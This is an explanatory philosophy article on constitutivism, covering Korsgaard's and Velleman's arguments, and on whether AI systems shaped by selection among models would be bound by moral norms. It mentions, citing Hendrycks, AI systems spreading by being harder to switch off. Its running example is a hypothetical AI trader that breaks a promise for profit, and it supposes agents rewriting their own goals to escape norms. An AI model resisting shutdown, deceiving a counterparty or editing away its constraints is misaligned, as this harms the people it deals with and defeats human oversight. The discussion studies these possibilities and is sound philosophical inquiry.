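# Constitutivism: whether agents that survive selection must be bound by moral norms

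## What constitutivism claims and how selection enters the argument

Constitutivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which some norms bind every agent simply because it is an agent. A norm is a standard for correct or incorrect conduct, and a reason is a consideration that counts in favor of doing something. Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and other philosophers have developed the view since the 1990s, largely to explain how moral requirements can bind people who do not care about them. The view bears on artificial intelligence because most versions of it do not depend on agents being human. If acting brings moral requirements with it, those requirements hold for any machine that acts, including distant successors of today's machines.

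The puzzle starts from the difference between hypothetical and categorical requirements. Most everyday requirements are hypothetical, meaning that they apply to a person only if he wants something. In an example from Katsafanas's handbook chapter *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (2018), Allen has a reason to go to the movies because he wants to see the film, and Betty has none because she does not. Now suppose that Allen would also like to murder his uncle for the inheritance, feels no compunction, and has a plan that he thinks carries no risk of getting caught. Every desire he has favors the murder, but most people still think he has a reason not to do it. A requirement like that is categorical because it applies to a person whatever he wants.

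Categorical requirements are hard to explain. If they rest on facts independent of anyone's motives, it is unclear what sort of facts these could be, or how recognizing one could move anybody to act. If they rest on motives, they seem not to bind Allen. Constitutivists try to solve this problem by looking for an aim that no agent can lack. A requirement that rests on such an aim depends on what the agent is after, as the trip to the movies does, but it applies to everyone, including Allen.

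### The chess analogy

A constitutive norm is a standard that applies to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. Chess is the standard example. A player who moves a rook diagonally has not made a chess move, because the rules determine what counts as one. A player who blunders into an easy checkmate has made a move, but a bad one. Both players have violated a constitutive norm.

For ethics the blunder is the more useful of the two cases. If norms of action all worked like the rule for rooks, nobody could ever act wrongly, since an act that broke the norm would not be an act. So constitutivists need a standard that still applies to actions that fall short of it, and the natural place to look is the aim of the activity. Katsafanas defines a constitutive aim as follows. An activity A constitutively aims at a goal G if and only if

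- every instance of A aims at G, and
- aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of A.

Checkmate seems to fit this definition for chess. Someone who pushes the pieces around legally, with no interest in winning or even drawing, isn't really playing. (People do sometimes play to lose. Katsafanas treats this as a more complex version of the game, in which a further aim overrides the usual one.)

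Having an aim does not by itself give an agent a reason, so the argument needs a principle that connects the two. Katsafanas calls this principle Success: if X aims at G, then G is a standard of success for X and generates reasons for action. For example, a chess player aims at checkmate and so has a reason to make the moves that bring it closer. If Success is true and every action has some constitutive aim, then every agent has a reason to do what promotes that aim, whatever else it wants.

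The form of the argument is fine, but it needs a defense of the claim that taking a nap, robbing a convenience store and writing a philosophy paper share an aim, and that this aim is rich enough to be interesting. Success also needs a defense, though Kantian constitutivists don't rely on it. They argue that acting commits an agent to a principle, and they derive the norms directly from that commitment.

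### Authority and moral content

Even if a constitutivist finds norms in the nature of action, two things are still missing, and they are easy to confuse.

One is authority, a norm's power to give a real reason to comply, beyond merely classifying conduct as correct or incorrect. The nature of a knife settles what makes a knife good: it cuts well. It doesn't follow that anybody has a reason to look after good knives, and if a murderer is holding one, the thing to do may be to destroy it. Chess has the same limitation. Its norms have a claim on people who are playing, and anyone can stop playing. Constitutivists usually reply that agency differs from chess in being inescapable, since nobody can step outside of it or decline it, not even in order to ask whether to be an agent. (David Enoch's "shmagency" objection, which has a section of its own below, is that a being could resemble an agent,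 lack the crucial feature, and not mind.)

The other is moral content, meaning how much regard for others the norm requires. A norm could have full authority and no moral content. The standard example is the instrumental principle, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to its ends. Katsafanas notes that the least ambitious constitutivism would derive only this principle. At the other extreme, Korsgaard hopes to derive roughly the whole of Enlightenment morality. Velleman's position is in between, with norms that favor morality without requiring it.

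The norms that can be derived from a definition of action depend heavily on what the definition already includes. Katsafanas illustrates this with driving. If driving is defined as operating a vehicle in obedience to the traffic laws, then all drivers have a reason to stop at red lights. But that definition is false, since people drive without caring about the law, and it already contains the result. Defining driving as operating a vehicle is correct, but very little follows from it. Definitions of action face the same difficulty, which is called the thin-basis problem.

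The main families of constitutivism differ over what they put in:

- Kantians hold that to act is to act on a principle, and that the principle must be one every rational agent could share.
- Humeans start from an agent who wants or values things and has to pursue them coherently, and most of them expect the resulting norms to vary with what the agent values.
- Nietzscheans, Katsafanas among them, start from the psychology of drives and argue that every action aims partly at meeting and overcoming resistance.
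- Aristotelians look to the kind of living thing the agent is, so that human norms come from human nature rather than from agency as such.

### The conditions for selection

None of this involves evolution so far. Selection comes in as a reason to expect that agents of some kind will keep appearing, whatever the designers of the first ones had in mind. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three conditions:

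1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects how many descendants they leave.
3. Unequal copying: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, which is to say that they differ in fitness.

While the three conditions hold, the population evolves. Lewontin stresses that the conditions are very general. Traits can be inherited through culture instead of genes, and selection can occur even when resources are not scarce. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. He also describes test-tube experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues watched bare RNA molecules evolve. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, if the two populations start out equal,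 the mutant one will be about 1,400 times larger after 41 minutes. RNA molecules have no reasons for anything, so getting from selection to agency takes a further argument.

The general bookkeeping for all such processes is the Price equation, which contains no biology at all:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is how much of some trait an individual has, $w$ is how many successors it leaves, $\Delta z$ is how far its successors differ from it on average, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term covers changes during transmission, such as mutation, learning or deliberate redesign.

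Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems would meet the three conditions, because different users want different systems, new systems reuse the code, data or behavior of old ones, and some systems spread further than others by being more useful or harder to switch off. In 2023 this was mostly a forecast. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, have since traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One tree, which descends from a language model by IBM, has 147 members over five generations. Only two of the original model's eighteen direct descendants have descendants of their own, so some models are copied more than others.

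Laufer and colleagues also found that models in the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, as inheritance predicts. They measured resemblance using metadata and documentation (licenses, languages, tasks), so the finding is better evidence about how developers label models than about how the models behave. Oddly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child, likely because developers keep changing their models in the same ways. If so, a good deal of the change is deliberate redesign, which belongs in the transmission term of the equation.

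By 2026 the repository held more than three million models. Gilestro (2026) writes in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that most of them derive from a few base models through further training, imitation of another model's output, or averaging the weights of several models. He counts such populations as evolving "in the technical sense".

Selection here means selection among whole trained models and their lineages, because the argument concerns distant descendants. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term this way and treats training as more like the growth of a single organism. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it more broadly, counting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step during training, as the most salient selection pressure on today's systems.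 *Task Ecologies* shows that a population of models is Darwinian if descendants inherit a lot from their parents, lineages vary, and more successful models are more likely to serve as the basis for new ones. Its predictions about where such a population will end up rest on stronger assumptions, including a fairly stable environment. These assumptions suit small laboratory populations better than commercial markets.

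So the bare conditions are not very demanding, and even critics of evolutionary arguments about AI tend to grant them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, one such critic, agrees in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works just as well in software as in carbon. The disagreement is about who or what does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think AI development looks more like animal domestication, where breeders can select for docility if they want it.

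### Thin and thick agents

The word "agent" is also ambiguous, which could undermine the argument if it went unnoticed. In the thin sense, an agent is any system that reliably steers toward some outcome, such as a thermostat or a program that books flights. In the thick sense, an agent can step back from its impulses or goals and decide which of them give it reasons. From here on, "reflective agent" means an agent in the thick sense.

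Writers on AI and evolution mostly use "agent" in the thin sense. The agents that worry Hendrycks have flexible behavior, autonomy and the capacity to influence the world directly, and a system could have all of these without reflecting on its goals. Constitutivists mostly need a thicker sense. *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a group of theories that depend on separating full-fledged action from "mere activity", and where a theorist draws that line greatly affects their moral conclusions. Korsgaard requires that an action come from the person as a whole, and derives Kantian ethics from this requirement. Candace Vogler requires little more than steps toward an end, and concludes that a thoroughly vicious person can be perfectly rational.

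An argument that shows selection producing thin agents, and then applies to them norms derived from thick agency, proves nothing.

### The full argument

Hendrycks also considers the hope that smarter AIs will simply reason their way to morality. For this to protect anyone, he points out, three things would have to be true: reason can discover which moral claims are correct, the correct ones are good for humans, and AIs that know them will act on them. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines two ways of arguing that very high intelligence guarantees good goals, and rejects both. Constitutivism offers a different starting point, since it derives norms from acting rather than from being clever. Spelled out in full, the argument has seven premises:

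1. Selection among AI systems keeps producing reflective agents.
2. Reflective agency has constitutive norms.
3. Those norms have authority over every reflective agent.
4. Reflective agents by and large comply with them.
5. The norms have moral content.
6. The norms protect the beings people care about, including moral patients (beings that can be wronged) that cannot themselves act on reasons.
7. The norms survive self-modification, so that agents able to rewrite their own goals do not slip out from under them.

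If all seven are true, the distant descendants of today's systems will treat humans and other vulnerable beings decently without anyone having to make them do so.

Each premise can fail independently. Selection might produce systems that compete very successfully but never reflect, and so are not agents to whom the norms of reflective agency apply. Reflective actions might share no interesting aim or principle, or they might share one with no more authority than the rules of chess have over someone who has stopped playing. Agents might have excellent reasons to behave well and ignore them, as people often do. They might comply perfectly with norms that require only coherence. They might respect one another as fellow reasoners while giving no weight to animals, infants or, if the gap in ability grows wide enough, human adults. An agent that meets every condition might also later edit itself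 into something to which the norms no longer apply.

To show that the survivors of selection will be subject to moral norms, a constitutivist needs only premises 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 of the seven. Adding premise 4 turns this into a prediction about behavior, and adding premise 6 makes the prediction reassuring to humans. As an illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as statistically independent would give the five-premise conclusion a chance of about 33% and the conclusion that needs all seven about 21%.

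Premises 1 and 5 are surely related, though. The richer the notion of reflective agency, the easier it is to find moral content in it (premise 5), but the harder it is to show that selection will keep producing agents of that kind (premise 1).

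## Korsgaard: acting as a way of making oneself one agent

Korsgaard's theory is the most ambitious version of constitutivism because it tries to derive a requirement to respect everyone from the bare fact that someone acts. She set it out in *The Sources of Normativity* (lectures given in 1992, published in 1996) and reworked it in *Self-Constitution* (2009). Her main idea is that a reflective being starts out with conflicting impulses and becomes a single agent by choosing among them on principle. She calls this self-constitution.

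A single example can test every step of the argument. Suppose that an AI system trades metals on its own account and has promised to sell 1,000 tonnes of copper to a much smaller rival. Before delivery, the price rises and another buyer offers $300 a tonne more, so the trader would earn an extra $300,000 by breaking its promise. The rival will probably go bankrupt without the copper. It can't afford to sue, and nobody else will find out. Suppose also that the trader is a reflective agent, because Korsgaard's argument applies only to reflective agents.

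### Stepping back, and the need for a principle

Korsgaard thinks that a lower animal believes what it perceives and does what it wants, without attending to its perceptions and desires themselves. People can attend to their desires, which gives them some distance from them. Someone who notices a strong desire can ask whether it is really a reason to act, and the strength of the desire doesn't settle the question. On Korsgaard's account, an impulse gives a person a reason if it survives this scrutiny. The trader, for example, is tempted by the $300,000 and asks whether to act on that desire.

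According to Pendlebury (2025), several critics object that the image of stepping back makes a person's desires look like alien forces, unfit to serve even as provisional reasons, though some of them doubt that Korsgaard means this. If desires are provisional reasons, an agent could act on each one unless something counted against it, and would have less need for a principle. But desires conflict, and an agent who has stepped back from two conflicting desires still has to decide what to do.

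Korsgaard takes the next step of her argument from Kant. A free will can't take its law from anything outside itself, which for Kant includes the person's own desires. But a will is a kind of cause, and causes operate by laws, so the will must have a law of its own. Since nothing outside the will determines this law's content, the only condition on it is that it be a law. This gives what Korsgaard calls the "categorical imperative," the requirement to act only on maxims that you can will to be laws.

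A maxim states an act together with its purpose, and Korsgaard uses a case from Plato to show why both parts matter. A man looking after a friend's weapon might refuse to return it because he wants it for himself, or because the friend has gone mad and may hurt someone. The act is the same in both cases, but only the second maxim is good. The trader's maxim is to break a promise to earn $300,000, and whether that can be a law depends on questions still open at this point in the argument.

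### Acting as a whole

*Self-Constitution* reaches the same requirement by asking what makes a movement somebody's action rather than something that happens inside her. Korsgaard answers that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a long review of the book, explains that Korsgaard derives two requirements from this definition. The agent must be effective, because she must actually bring the end about, and autonomous, because she herself must bring it about, not merely some force at work in her.

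Garnett illustrates the second requirement with a political comparison. When Canada's foreign minister demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, Canada makes the demand, because its constitution gives the minister the role of speaking for the country. A Canadian pundit who demands the same thing speaks only as a private person. Korsgaard thinks a person needs something similar to Canada's constitution. A desire that bypasses deliberation and moves her directly is like the pundit, and she acts as a whole only when her desires go through a procedure that has the authority to decide for her. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), Korsgaard argued that Plato's justice and Kant's categorical imperative are both norms for action because they are ways of achieving this unity.

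Suppose that the trading system's component for tracking short-term profit cancels the shipment before the system has weighed whether to deliver. The copper doesn't arrive, but on Korsgaard's view the trader hasn't acted. To break its promise *as a trader*, it has to decide to cancel through whatever procedure it has for settling conflicts. Nothing in the argument so far rules out that this procedure would result in a cancellation.

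### Taking the means

The requirement to be effective yields the instrumental principle. For Korsgaard, willing an end involves committing yourself to the necessary means, unless you find a reason to revise the end. Someone who has resolved to learn Greek and never opens a book therefore fails by a standard that was part of her own resolution. The principle is constitutive because it is already part of willing an end and doesn't have to be added as a further desire or belief. If it were only a further belief, she would presumably need another principle in order to apply it, and so on indefinitely.

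In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard also argues that the instrumental principle can't require us to take the means to our ends unless other norms direct us to adopt certain ends. Her reasoning is roughly that if my end is just whatever I currently want most, I can drop it the moment the means become tiresome without making a mistake. This would rule out the modest constitutivism that derives only the instrumental principle. She thinks Kant himself misunderstood the normativity of this principle, and she blames that error for flaws in both of his attempts to find a foundation for the moral law.

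R. Jay Wallace, in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001), objects to treating an act of will as the endorsement of a normative principle, because this cannot account for people who act against their better judgment. A smoker who thinks she shouldn't have another cigarette may still intend to have one and look for matches. The objection seems right, but it leaves most of the instrumental principle intact. A smoker who wants a cigarette but won't look for matches is still failing by her own standards, whether or not she endorses anything.

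This step doesn't favor either of the trader's options. The trader must book the ship if it decides to deliver, or close the deal with the other buyer before the price falls if it decides to sell there instead. Korsgaard is probably right that the trader needs some norm for choosing its ends, but "maximize long-run profit" is such a norm.

### A will that generalizes nothing

The next step is the argument against "particularistic willing", which means willing a maxim for this one occasion while committing yourself to nothing about any other. Korsgaard doesn't demand rules without exceptions. She asks only that a person who makes an exception be able to point to a relevant difference, and calls such a maxim provisionally universal. Garnett reconstructs the argument against doing less than this as follows:

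1. A being that identifies only with its impulses, and with no principle for choosing among them, is not an agent but "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
2. Someone who wills particularistically can only identify with her impulses.
3. So someone who wills particularistically is not an agent.

If the trader says "I'm breaking this promise, and this implies nothing about what I'd do in a case just like it", Korsgaard would reply that the desire for $300,000 happened to be the strongest, and that there was no agent who chose to act on it.

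Garnett argues against both premises. His counterexample to the first is Harry Frankfurt's case of a mother who has concluded that she should give up her child for adoption, but finds that she can't when she has the papers in front of her. She sides with her desire to keep the child. She doesn't think that other mothers should do the same, or that she would do so with a later child, but the decision seems about as fully hers as a decision can be.

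Korsgaard answers cases of this kind in a footnote. She argues that a person who refuses to generalize can identify herself only as whoever is acting on her present impulse, and that this thought is empty. Garnett replies that you can recognize a thing as one of a type and still want only that particular thing, as a child can know that his blanket is a blanket and refuse an identical one.

He also points out that I can step back from my principles as well as my desires, and see my commitment to a principle as one more force at work in me. Korsgaard says that the regress stops at principles that are constitutive of acting, but the argument was supposed to establish whether the categorical imperative is one of them.

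I'd be surprised if anyone could be an agent for long without generalizing at all, though.

A defender of Korsgaard might argue, with some justification, that a trader that settled every case from scratch couldn't make plans or keep accounts. But a policy would be enough to avoid this. A trader whose policy is to honor promises only to firms that can retaliate has a settled way of choosing that covers future cases, so its decisions are more than a series of accidents. It needn't think that any other trader has a reason to do the same. The argument therefore supports at most generalizing over one's own future choices, not over all agents.

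Korsgaard does have a richer notion of unity, which comes in degrees. She needs it partly to explain how a defective action can still be an action. Her example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes out for air, stops for a book, follows a friend to a bar, gets a headache from the noise and goes home with nothing done. She thinks he is barely unified, but a just person with bad luck could have exactly the same evening. Garnett points out that Jeremy also follows one principle all evening, which is to act on his strongest current desire.

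So Jeremy has the unity that the argument against particularistic willing requires. If he lacks unity in some further sense, Korsgaard needs a further argument that agents must have it. Garnett notes that the two senses are easy to confuse. Republican constitutions separate powers on purpose, and nobody considers them defective for that reason, even though a constitution is supposed to unify a state. Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, likewise argues that the task of integrating oneself is not sufficient on its own.

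### Whose law?

Korsgaard doesn't think morality follows from the claim that every agent must act on universal laws. Every law is universal over some domain, and the argument so far leaves that domain unspecified. She therefore separates the categorical imperative from what she calls the moral law, which allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as terms for living and working together. Kant calls the community of all rational beings the Kingdom of Ends.

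What fills the gap is a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. She may think of herself as a parent, a doctor, a citizen or the steward of her own interests, and each description brings its own law. The trader has the same range of options:

| How the trader sees itself | Its law | What happens to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Servant of its desires | Act on the strongest desire of the moment | Depends on the moment |
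| Steward of its own interests | Do what pays best over the long run | It breaks the promise, since nobody will find out |
| Member of a trade association | Do what serves the members | Depends on whether the rival is a member |
| Citizen of the Kingdom of Ends | Do only what all rational beings could agree to | It keeps the promise |

The second trader's maxim probably fails Kant's test, because if everyone broke promises that nobody could enforce, weak firms would stop accepting them. But the test depends on what would happen if *everyone* acted on the maxim, so its scope already includes all rational beings, and Korsgaard admits that she hasn't yet justified that scope.

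Korsgaard's argument starts with the value of humanity, by which she means our nature as beings who need a practical identity. Someone who cares about being a good doctor can ask why it matters that she live up to this identity. Korsgaard answers that the doctor is a reflective animal who can't act without some such identity. The doctor must therefore value being that sort of animal, or she will have no reason to do anything. Kant similarly argued that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and so must take ourselves to be important.

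A common objection is that a condition of valuing things need not itself be valuable. For example, nobody can value anything without oxygen, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is valuable for its own sake. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, reports that Korsgaard has since retreated to the more modest claim that in valuing anything, we express a value we necessarily place on ourselves.

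The modest claim is more plausible, but it makes the next problem more pressing. If the trader must value itself, consistency requires it to admit that the rival must value *itself*. This is universal egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own good, and it is consistent. In *Self-Constitution* Korsgaard imagines two people who hold this view and want the same object. Each agrees that the other has a reason to shoot, and each concludes: "I think I'd better try very hard to shoot you first". The trader can agree that the rival has good reason to want the copper and still sell it to someone else.

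Korsgaard accepts this objection. She adds that even if consistency worked, it would show only that I have an obligation to myself to treat you well, when the obligation should be to you. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, gives the example of a person who promises herself to smile at strangers more often. If she is grouchy one morning and doesn't smile, she breaks her promise but doesn't wrong the strangers. The trader, however, owes the copper to the rival.

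### Public reasons

Korsgaard needs reasons to be public, so that the rival's reasons have force for the trader too. She compares private reasons to toothbrushes, which are all pretty much alike, though each of us must have our own. She gives two main arguments that reasons can't be private.

The first is an analogy with Wittgenstein's argument against private language. Suppose that a man uses "S" for a sensation that he can't describe or identify in any other way. Then S is just whatever makes him feel like saying "S", so he can't misapply the word, and a word that nobody could misapply doesn't mean anything. Korsgaard concludes that meaning requires two parties, one who lays down how to use the word and one who can fail to comply. Reasons are normative in the same way, so they require two parties as well.

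She then argues that other people can give us reasons through language. It is nearly impossible to hear words in a language you know as mere noise, and if someone calls your name, you can't walk on as before, because you would now be ignoring her. Suppose the rival writes to the trader and asks how it would like to be treated this way by a bigger firm. In an argument that Korsgaard takes from Thomas Nagel, the trader realizes that it would resent such treatment, not merely dislike it, and would think the bigger firm obliged to stop. It would think so simply as someone being mistreated. The rival is also someone, so the trader is obliged to stop.

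This is the first point at which the argument condemns breaking the promise. Everything before it was compatible with taking the $300,000.

This is also the weakest part of the argument. The analogy with language shows at most that reasons must be communicable. Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument allows a personal language and excludes only one that nobody else could in principle understand. Selfish reasons are easy to understand. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to help. The two parties also don't have to be two people, since Korsgaard identifies them as the thinking self and the acting self, and the trader already has both.

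Nagel's argument depends on the move from disliking to resenting. A consistent egoist would dislike being cheated and try to prevent it, but would have no grounds for resentment, since it thinks the bigger firm has good reason to cheat. Korsgaard concedes that the argument fails for anyone who doesn't see herself as one person among others. She replies that no one is really like this, because hearing someone's words as words already involves acknowledging that she is someone. Yet one can acknowledge that a rival is someone who speaks and has interests without giving those interests any weight. The reply has some force as a claim about human psychology, since very few people can hear such an appeal and feel nothing. But a trading system could parse the message perfectly, predict the rival's next move, and truthfully answer that it wouldn't resent the same treatment.

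Korsgaard also appeals to ordinary cases of reasoning together, such as a student and a teacher looking for a time to meet. They seem to make one decision together, instead of each deciding privately and announcing the result. This description is often accurate, but it shows only that people can share reasons, not that they must, as her argument requires.

### Dealing with one's future self

The second argument, in *Self-Constitution*, does not rely on language. An agent has to remain unified over time, and Korsgaard thinks it can do so only if its reasons at one time have force for it at another. Her main example is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a contract to give the land away later. Only his wife can revoke the contract, and he makes her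 promise not to, even if he asks.

Korsgaard describes the young man as being in a civil war, because he treats his older self's reasons as obstacles, just as the two people who wanted the same object treated each other's reasons. She argues that "shared normative force is the glue that holds an agent together" and that, to avoid this conflict, he must regard his reasons as having force beyond his present self.

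The trader has a smaller version of the problem. It buys copper on Monday to deliver on Friday, which makes sense only if on Friday it treats Monday's reasons as reasons. If it can take on reasons from something other than its present self, perhaps it can't consistently refuse the rival's reasons.

Garnett answers with a variation on the nobleman. Suppose that socialism has only radicalized his feudal sense of duty, and he now thinks that each nobleman should give his land to his own serfs. This reason is private, since it doesn't require him to do anything about anyone else's serfs. But it applies to him at every age, so if he keeps the land later he will be irrational by the standard he holds now. Private reasons that cover a whole life can therefore unify an agent over time, which is what Korsgaard wants public reasons for. Likewise, "maximize *my* long-run profit" connects the trader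 on Monday to the trader on Friday without connecting either to the rival.

For software, the boundary might fall in an odd place, because several copies of the trader that shared plans and accounts would also need to respect one another's reasons in order to hold together. The copies could then cooperate a good deal with one another, but the rival would still be outside the boundary.

Even if the argument worked, it would seem to base the trader's obligation to deliver the copper on a fact about the trader, namely that it would otherwise stop being a unified agent. Samuel cites Tarasenko-Struc's charge that Korsgaard's conception of authority is egocentric, since on her view other people can obligate us only because we grant them that authority. Samuel doesn't claim to have proved that she can't answer this charge. Still, a rival's complaint about losing its business seems to have little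 to do with the trader's integrity.

### The Mafioso

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose commentary appears in the 1996 book, argued the point about identity using the example of an idealized Mafioso. This man doesn't believe in keeping promises or relieving suffering for their own sake. He lives by a code of strength and honor. When the code calls for something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself and does it, because backing out would mean he was no longer who he is.

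Almost everything in Korsgaard's account of obligation fits him. He reflects on his impulses, overrules some of them and acts on a principle. She says an obligation is unconditional when violating it would make a person lose an identity without which she would rather be dead, and he may well feel this way about his code. Cohen also doubted that wrongdoing generally threatens a person's identity. Downing notes in a blog post on the exchange that Cohen understood identity as "a matter of loyalty and identification". Cohen thought a person could see a wrong he does as entirely typical of himself.

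In reply, Korsgaard grants that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, because he has endorsed his code and endorsement creates obligations. But she adds that reflection has its own rule, which is to keep going until no further question remains. If he asked why it matters that he be strong and honorable, he would find that it depends on the value of his own humanity. That would commit him to the value of everyone's humanity, and so to giving up his life as a Mafioso.

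The second part of this reply depends on the earlier arguments for moving from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. If reasons can be private, the Mafioso can reflect for as long as he likes and discover only that he values himself. The rule about reflection also creates a problem for Korsgaard. If it binds him whether or not he endorses it, then some norms don't get their authority from endorsement. If it binds him only because he endorses it, he can reject it and stop reflecting early. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea makes a similar but more general complaint. He argues that Korsgaard can't justify the critical resources agents use to sort through their practical identities, so self-legislation ends up arbitrary.

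David Velleman thinks Korsgaard's replies to her critics commit her to a weaker view, which he calls concessive Kantianism. In "Willing the Law", a chapter of *Self to Self*, he describes a man who has no reason to be nicer to his wife, given what he cares about, but stays married to her. Each time he is unkind, he may be acting on the balance of his reasons. But it is irrational to be a man whose projects conflict so badly, and he can be criticized for not sorting his life out.

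This gives a constitutivist an argument to offer many wrongdoers, since most of them also love people, want to be trusted and make promises they half mean. The argument is weaker against a wrongdoer whose aims don't conflict. A trader that values only its own profit, and has set its policies accordingly, has no such conflict to resolve and may well be more unified than an honest competitor that also cares about its rivals.

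## Velleman: action as the attempt to make sense of oneself

David Velleman's account of action requires less of an agent than Korsgaard's does. The agent needs an interest in understanding what it is doing, but not a law that every rational being could accept. Velleman thinks this interest explains what reasons are, and that over time it pushes communities of agents toward something like morality, though it doesn't oblige any particular agent to behave well.

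### The parallel with belief

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, starts by observing that people can regard the same proposition as true in different ways. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that a bridge is closed regards this as true, and so does someone who daydreams about it, but neither of them believes it. Belief differs because it has the aim of regarding the proposition as true only if it is true. This aim needn't be a conscious goal, because it can belong to the mental processes that form and revise beliefs.

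This aim determines what counts as a reason for belief. A police notice is a reason to believe that the bridge is closed because it indicates that this is true. It is a reason for anyone forming a belief about it, whatever else they want. Someone with no inclination toward the truth about the bridge could ignore the notice without being irrational, because he wouldn't be forming beliefs about the bridge at all. So reasons for belief depend on an inclination, as Allen's reason to go to the movies does, but every believer has this inclination.

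Velleman wants reasons for action to work in the same way. If some inclination distinguishes agents from everything else, reasons that depend only on that inclination apply to every agent.

### Predicting an action and then doing it

Velleman looks for the inclination by comparing two catches. In one, a child accidentally brushes a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you fully realize that it is falling. In the other, an older child picks up the glass with a smirk and calls "catch!" Both catches involve the same movement and the same goal, but only the second is a full-blooded action. Having a goal is therefore not enough for full-blooded action, which also rules out thermostats and other agents in the thin sense.

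The first catch lacks conscious control, and Velleman explains control as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction:

1. You want to save the glass and believe that you can do so by reaching out.
2. You are also inclined to know what you're doing as you do it, so you hold back until you accept that you will reach out.
3. Once you accept this, the same inclination favors reaching out, since that would make you right about yourself.
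4. The inclination reinforces your desire to save the glass, and you reach.

You learn of a reflexive catch by observing it, but you know about a deliberate catch before you make it, and that knowledge helps cause the movement.

In 1996 Velleman called the aim of action autonomy, or conscious control. He later described the aim as self-understanding, which requires an agent to be able to explain its conduct as well as predict it. His main example, which he revisits in *Symposium on How We Get Along* (2014), is a person who is sobbing uncontrollably, then gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. Crying now makes sense to her, given her grief. If she hadn't been able to think of anything to cry about, she would have wondered why she was crying, and the tears would have tapered off.

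Her grief would explain her crying to an observer. It also gives her a reason to cry, because it makes crying something she can understand herself doing. For Velleman, an action makes sense if the agent's motives, habits and other characteristics would explain it. Saying that an action makes sense therefore doesn't express approval of it, though Velleman hopes to derive notions such as "appropriate" and "right" from this simpler one.

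### Where the options come from

People usually aren't after self-understanding. Someone who closes a door because of a draft wants to be warm. Velleman compares self-understanding to efficiency, which you can pursue only if you already have some other goal to pursue efficiently. Likewise, the things an agent might do come from motives such as grief, hunger or greed, which the aim of self-understanding can only reinforce or oppose. An agent also doesn't try to do as many intelligible things as possible, just as a sensible believer doesn't try to collect as many truths as possible.

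Hazlett (2009), in a review of *How We Get Along*, objects that this account still attributes an unnecessary thought to the agent. When he bites into a bagel, he says, he wants the bagel and isn't also trying to do something intelligible.

Velleman answers that the aim operates mostly below awareness. He cites half a century of social psychology research in which people come to believe things that experimenters have induced them to assert, and display emotions that experimenters have induced them to attribute to themselves. He regards practical reasoning as the small, conscious part of this process. The research is decent evidence that humans try to live up to their picture of themselves, but not that every possible agent does. A constitutivist needs the broader claim, which is also the one that would matter for an AI system.

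### Improvising oneself

Velleman's *How We Get Along* (2009) extends the account from crying to all action by comparing an agent to an improvising actor who plays himself. The agent works out what it would make sense for him to do, given what he wants, feels and is like, much as an improviser works out what his character would do. He is also the audience that has to understand the performance.

Schapiro explains in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency* (2014) that the agent fits his behavior to his picture of himself and also fits the picture to who he is. A man can become brave by thinking of himself as brave, if he then comes to act bravely. If he doesn't, he has tried to enact a disposition he lacks, which is how Velleman explains weakness of will. Velleman takes the main danger to agency to be inauthenticity, rather than disunity as Korsgaard does, because animals also have conflicting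 motives but only a reflective agent can be false to itself.

Morality becomes relevant when improvisers have to deal with one another. Whether my next move makes sense depends on your reply, and your reply depends on what you took me to be doing. Improvisers therefore need shared scenarios, such as ordering a meal or welcoming a guest, in which everyone knows roughly what to expect.

Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, adds that people have to interpret one another quickly, which they can do only by assuming that others believe and want much the same things as they do. Each person therefore has to be ordinary enough for this assumption to hold. For example, a passion for bottle caps is harmless, but a person who laughs at manhole covers will be hard to deal with.

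The same book describes software that can set goals and revise plans by itself but still doesn't seem like a person. Computer scientists in Memphis, for example, built a program to negotiate with US Navy sailors about their next postings. The Navy wanted sailors to forget that they were writing to a computer, so the designers gave it simulated emotions, including impatience with sailors who left things to the last minute. Velleman thinks that however well a program plans, it won't be convincing as a person unless it seems aware of how others will interpret it. If he is right, an AI system could be very good at planning and have no concern for being understood.

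### Why "pro-moral" and not moral

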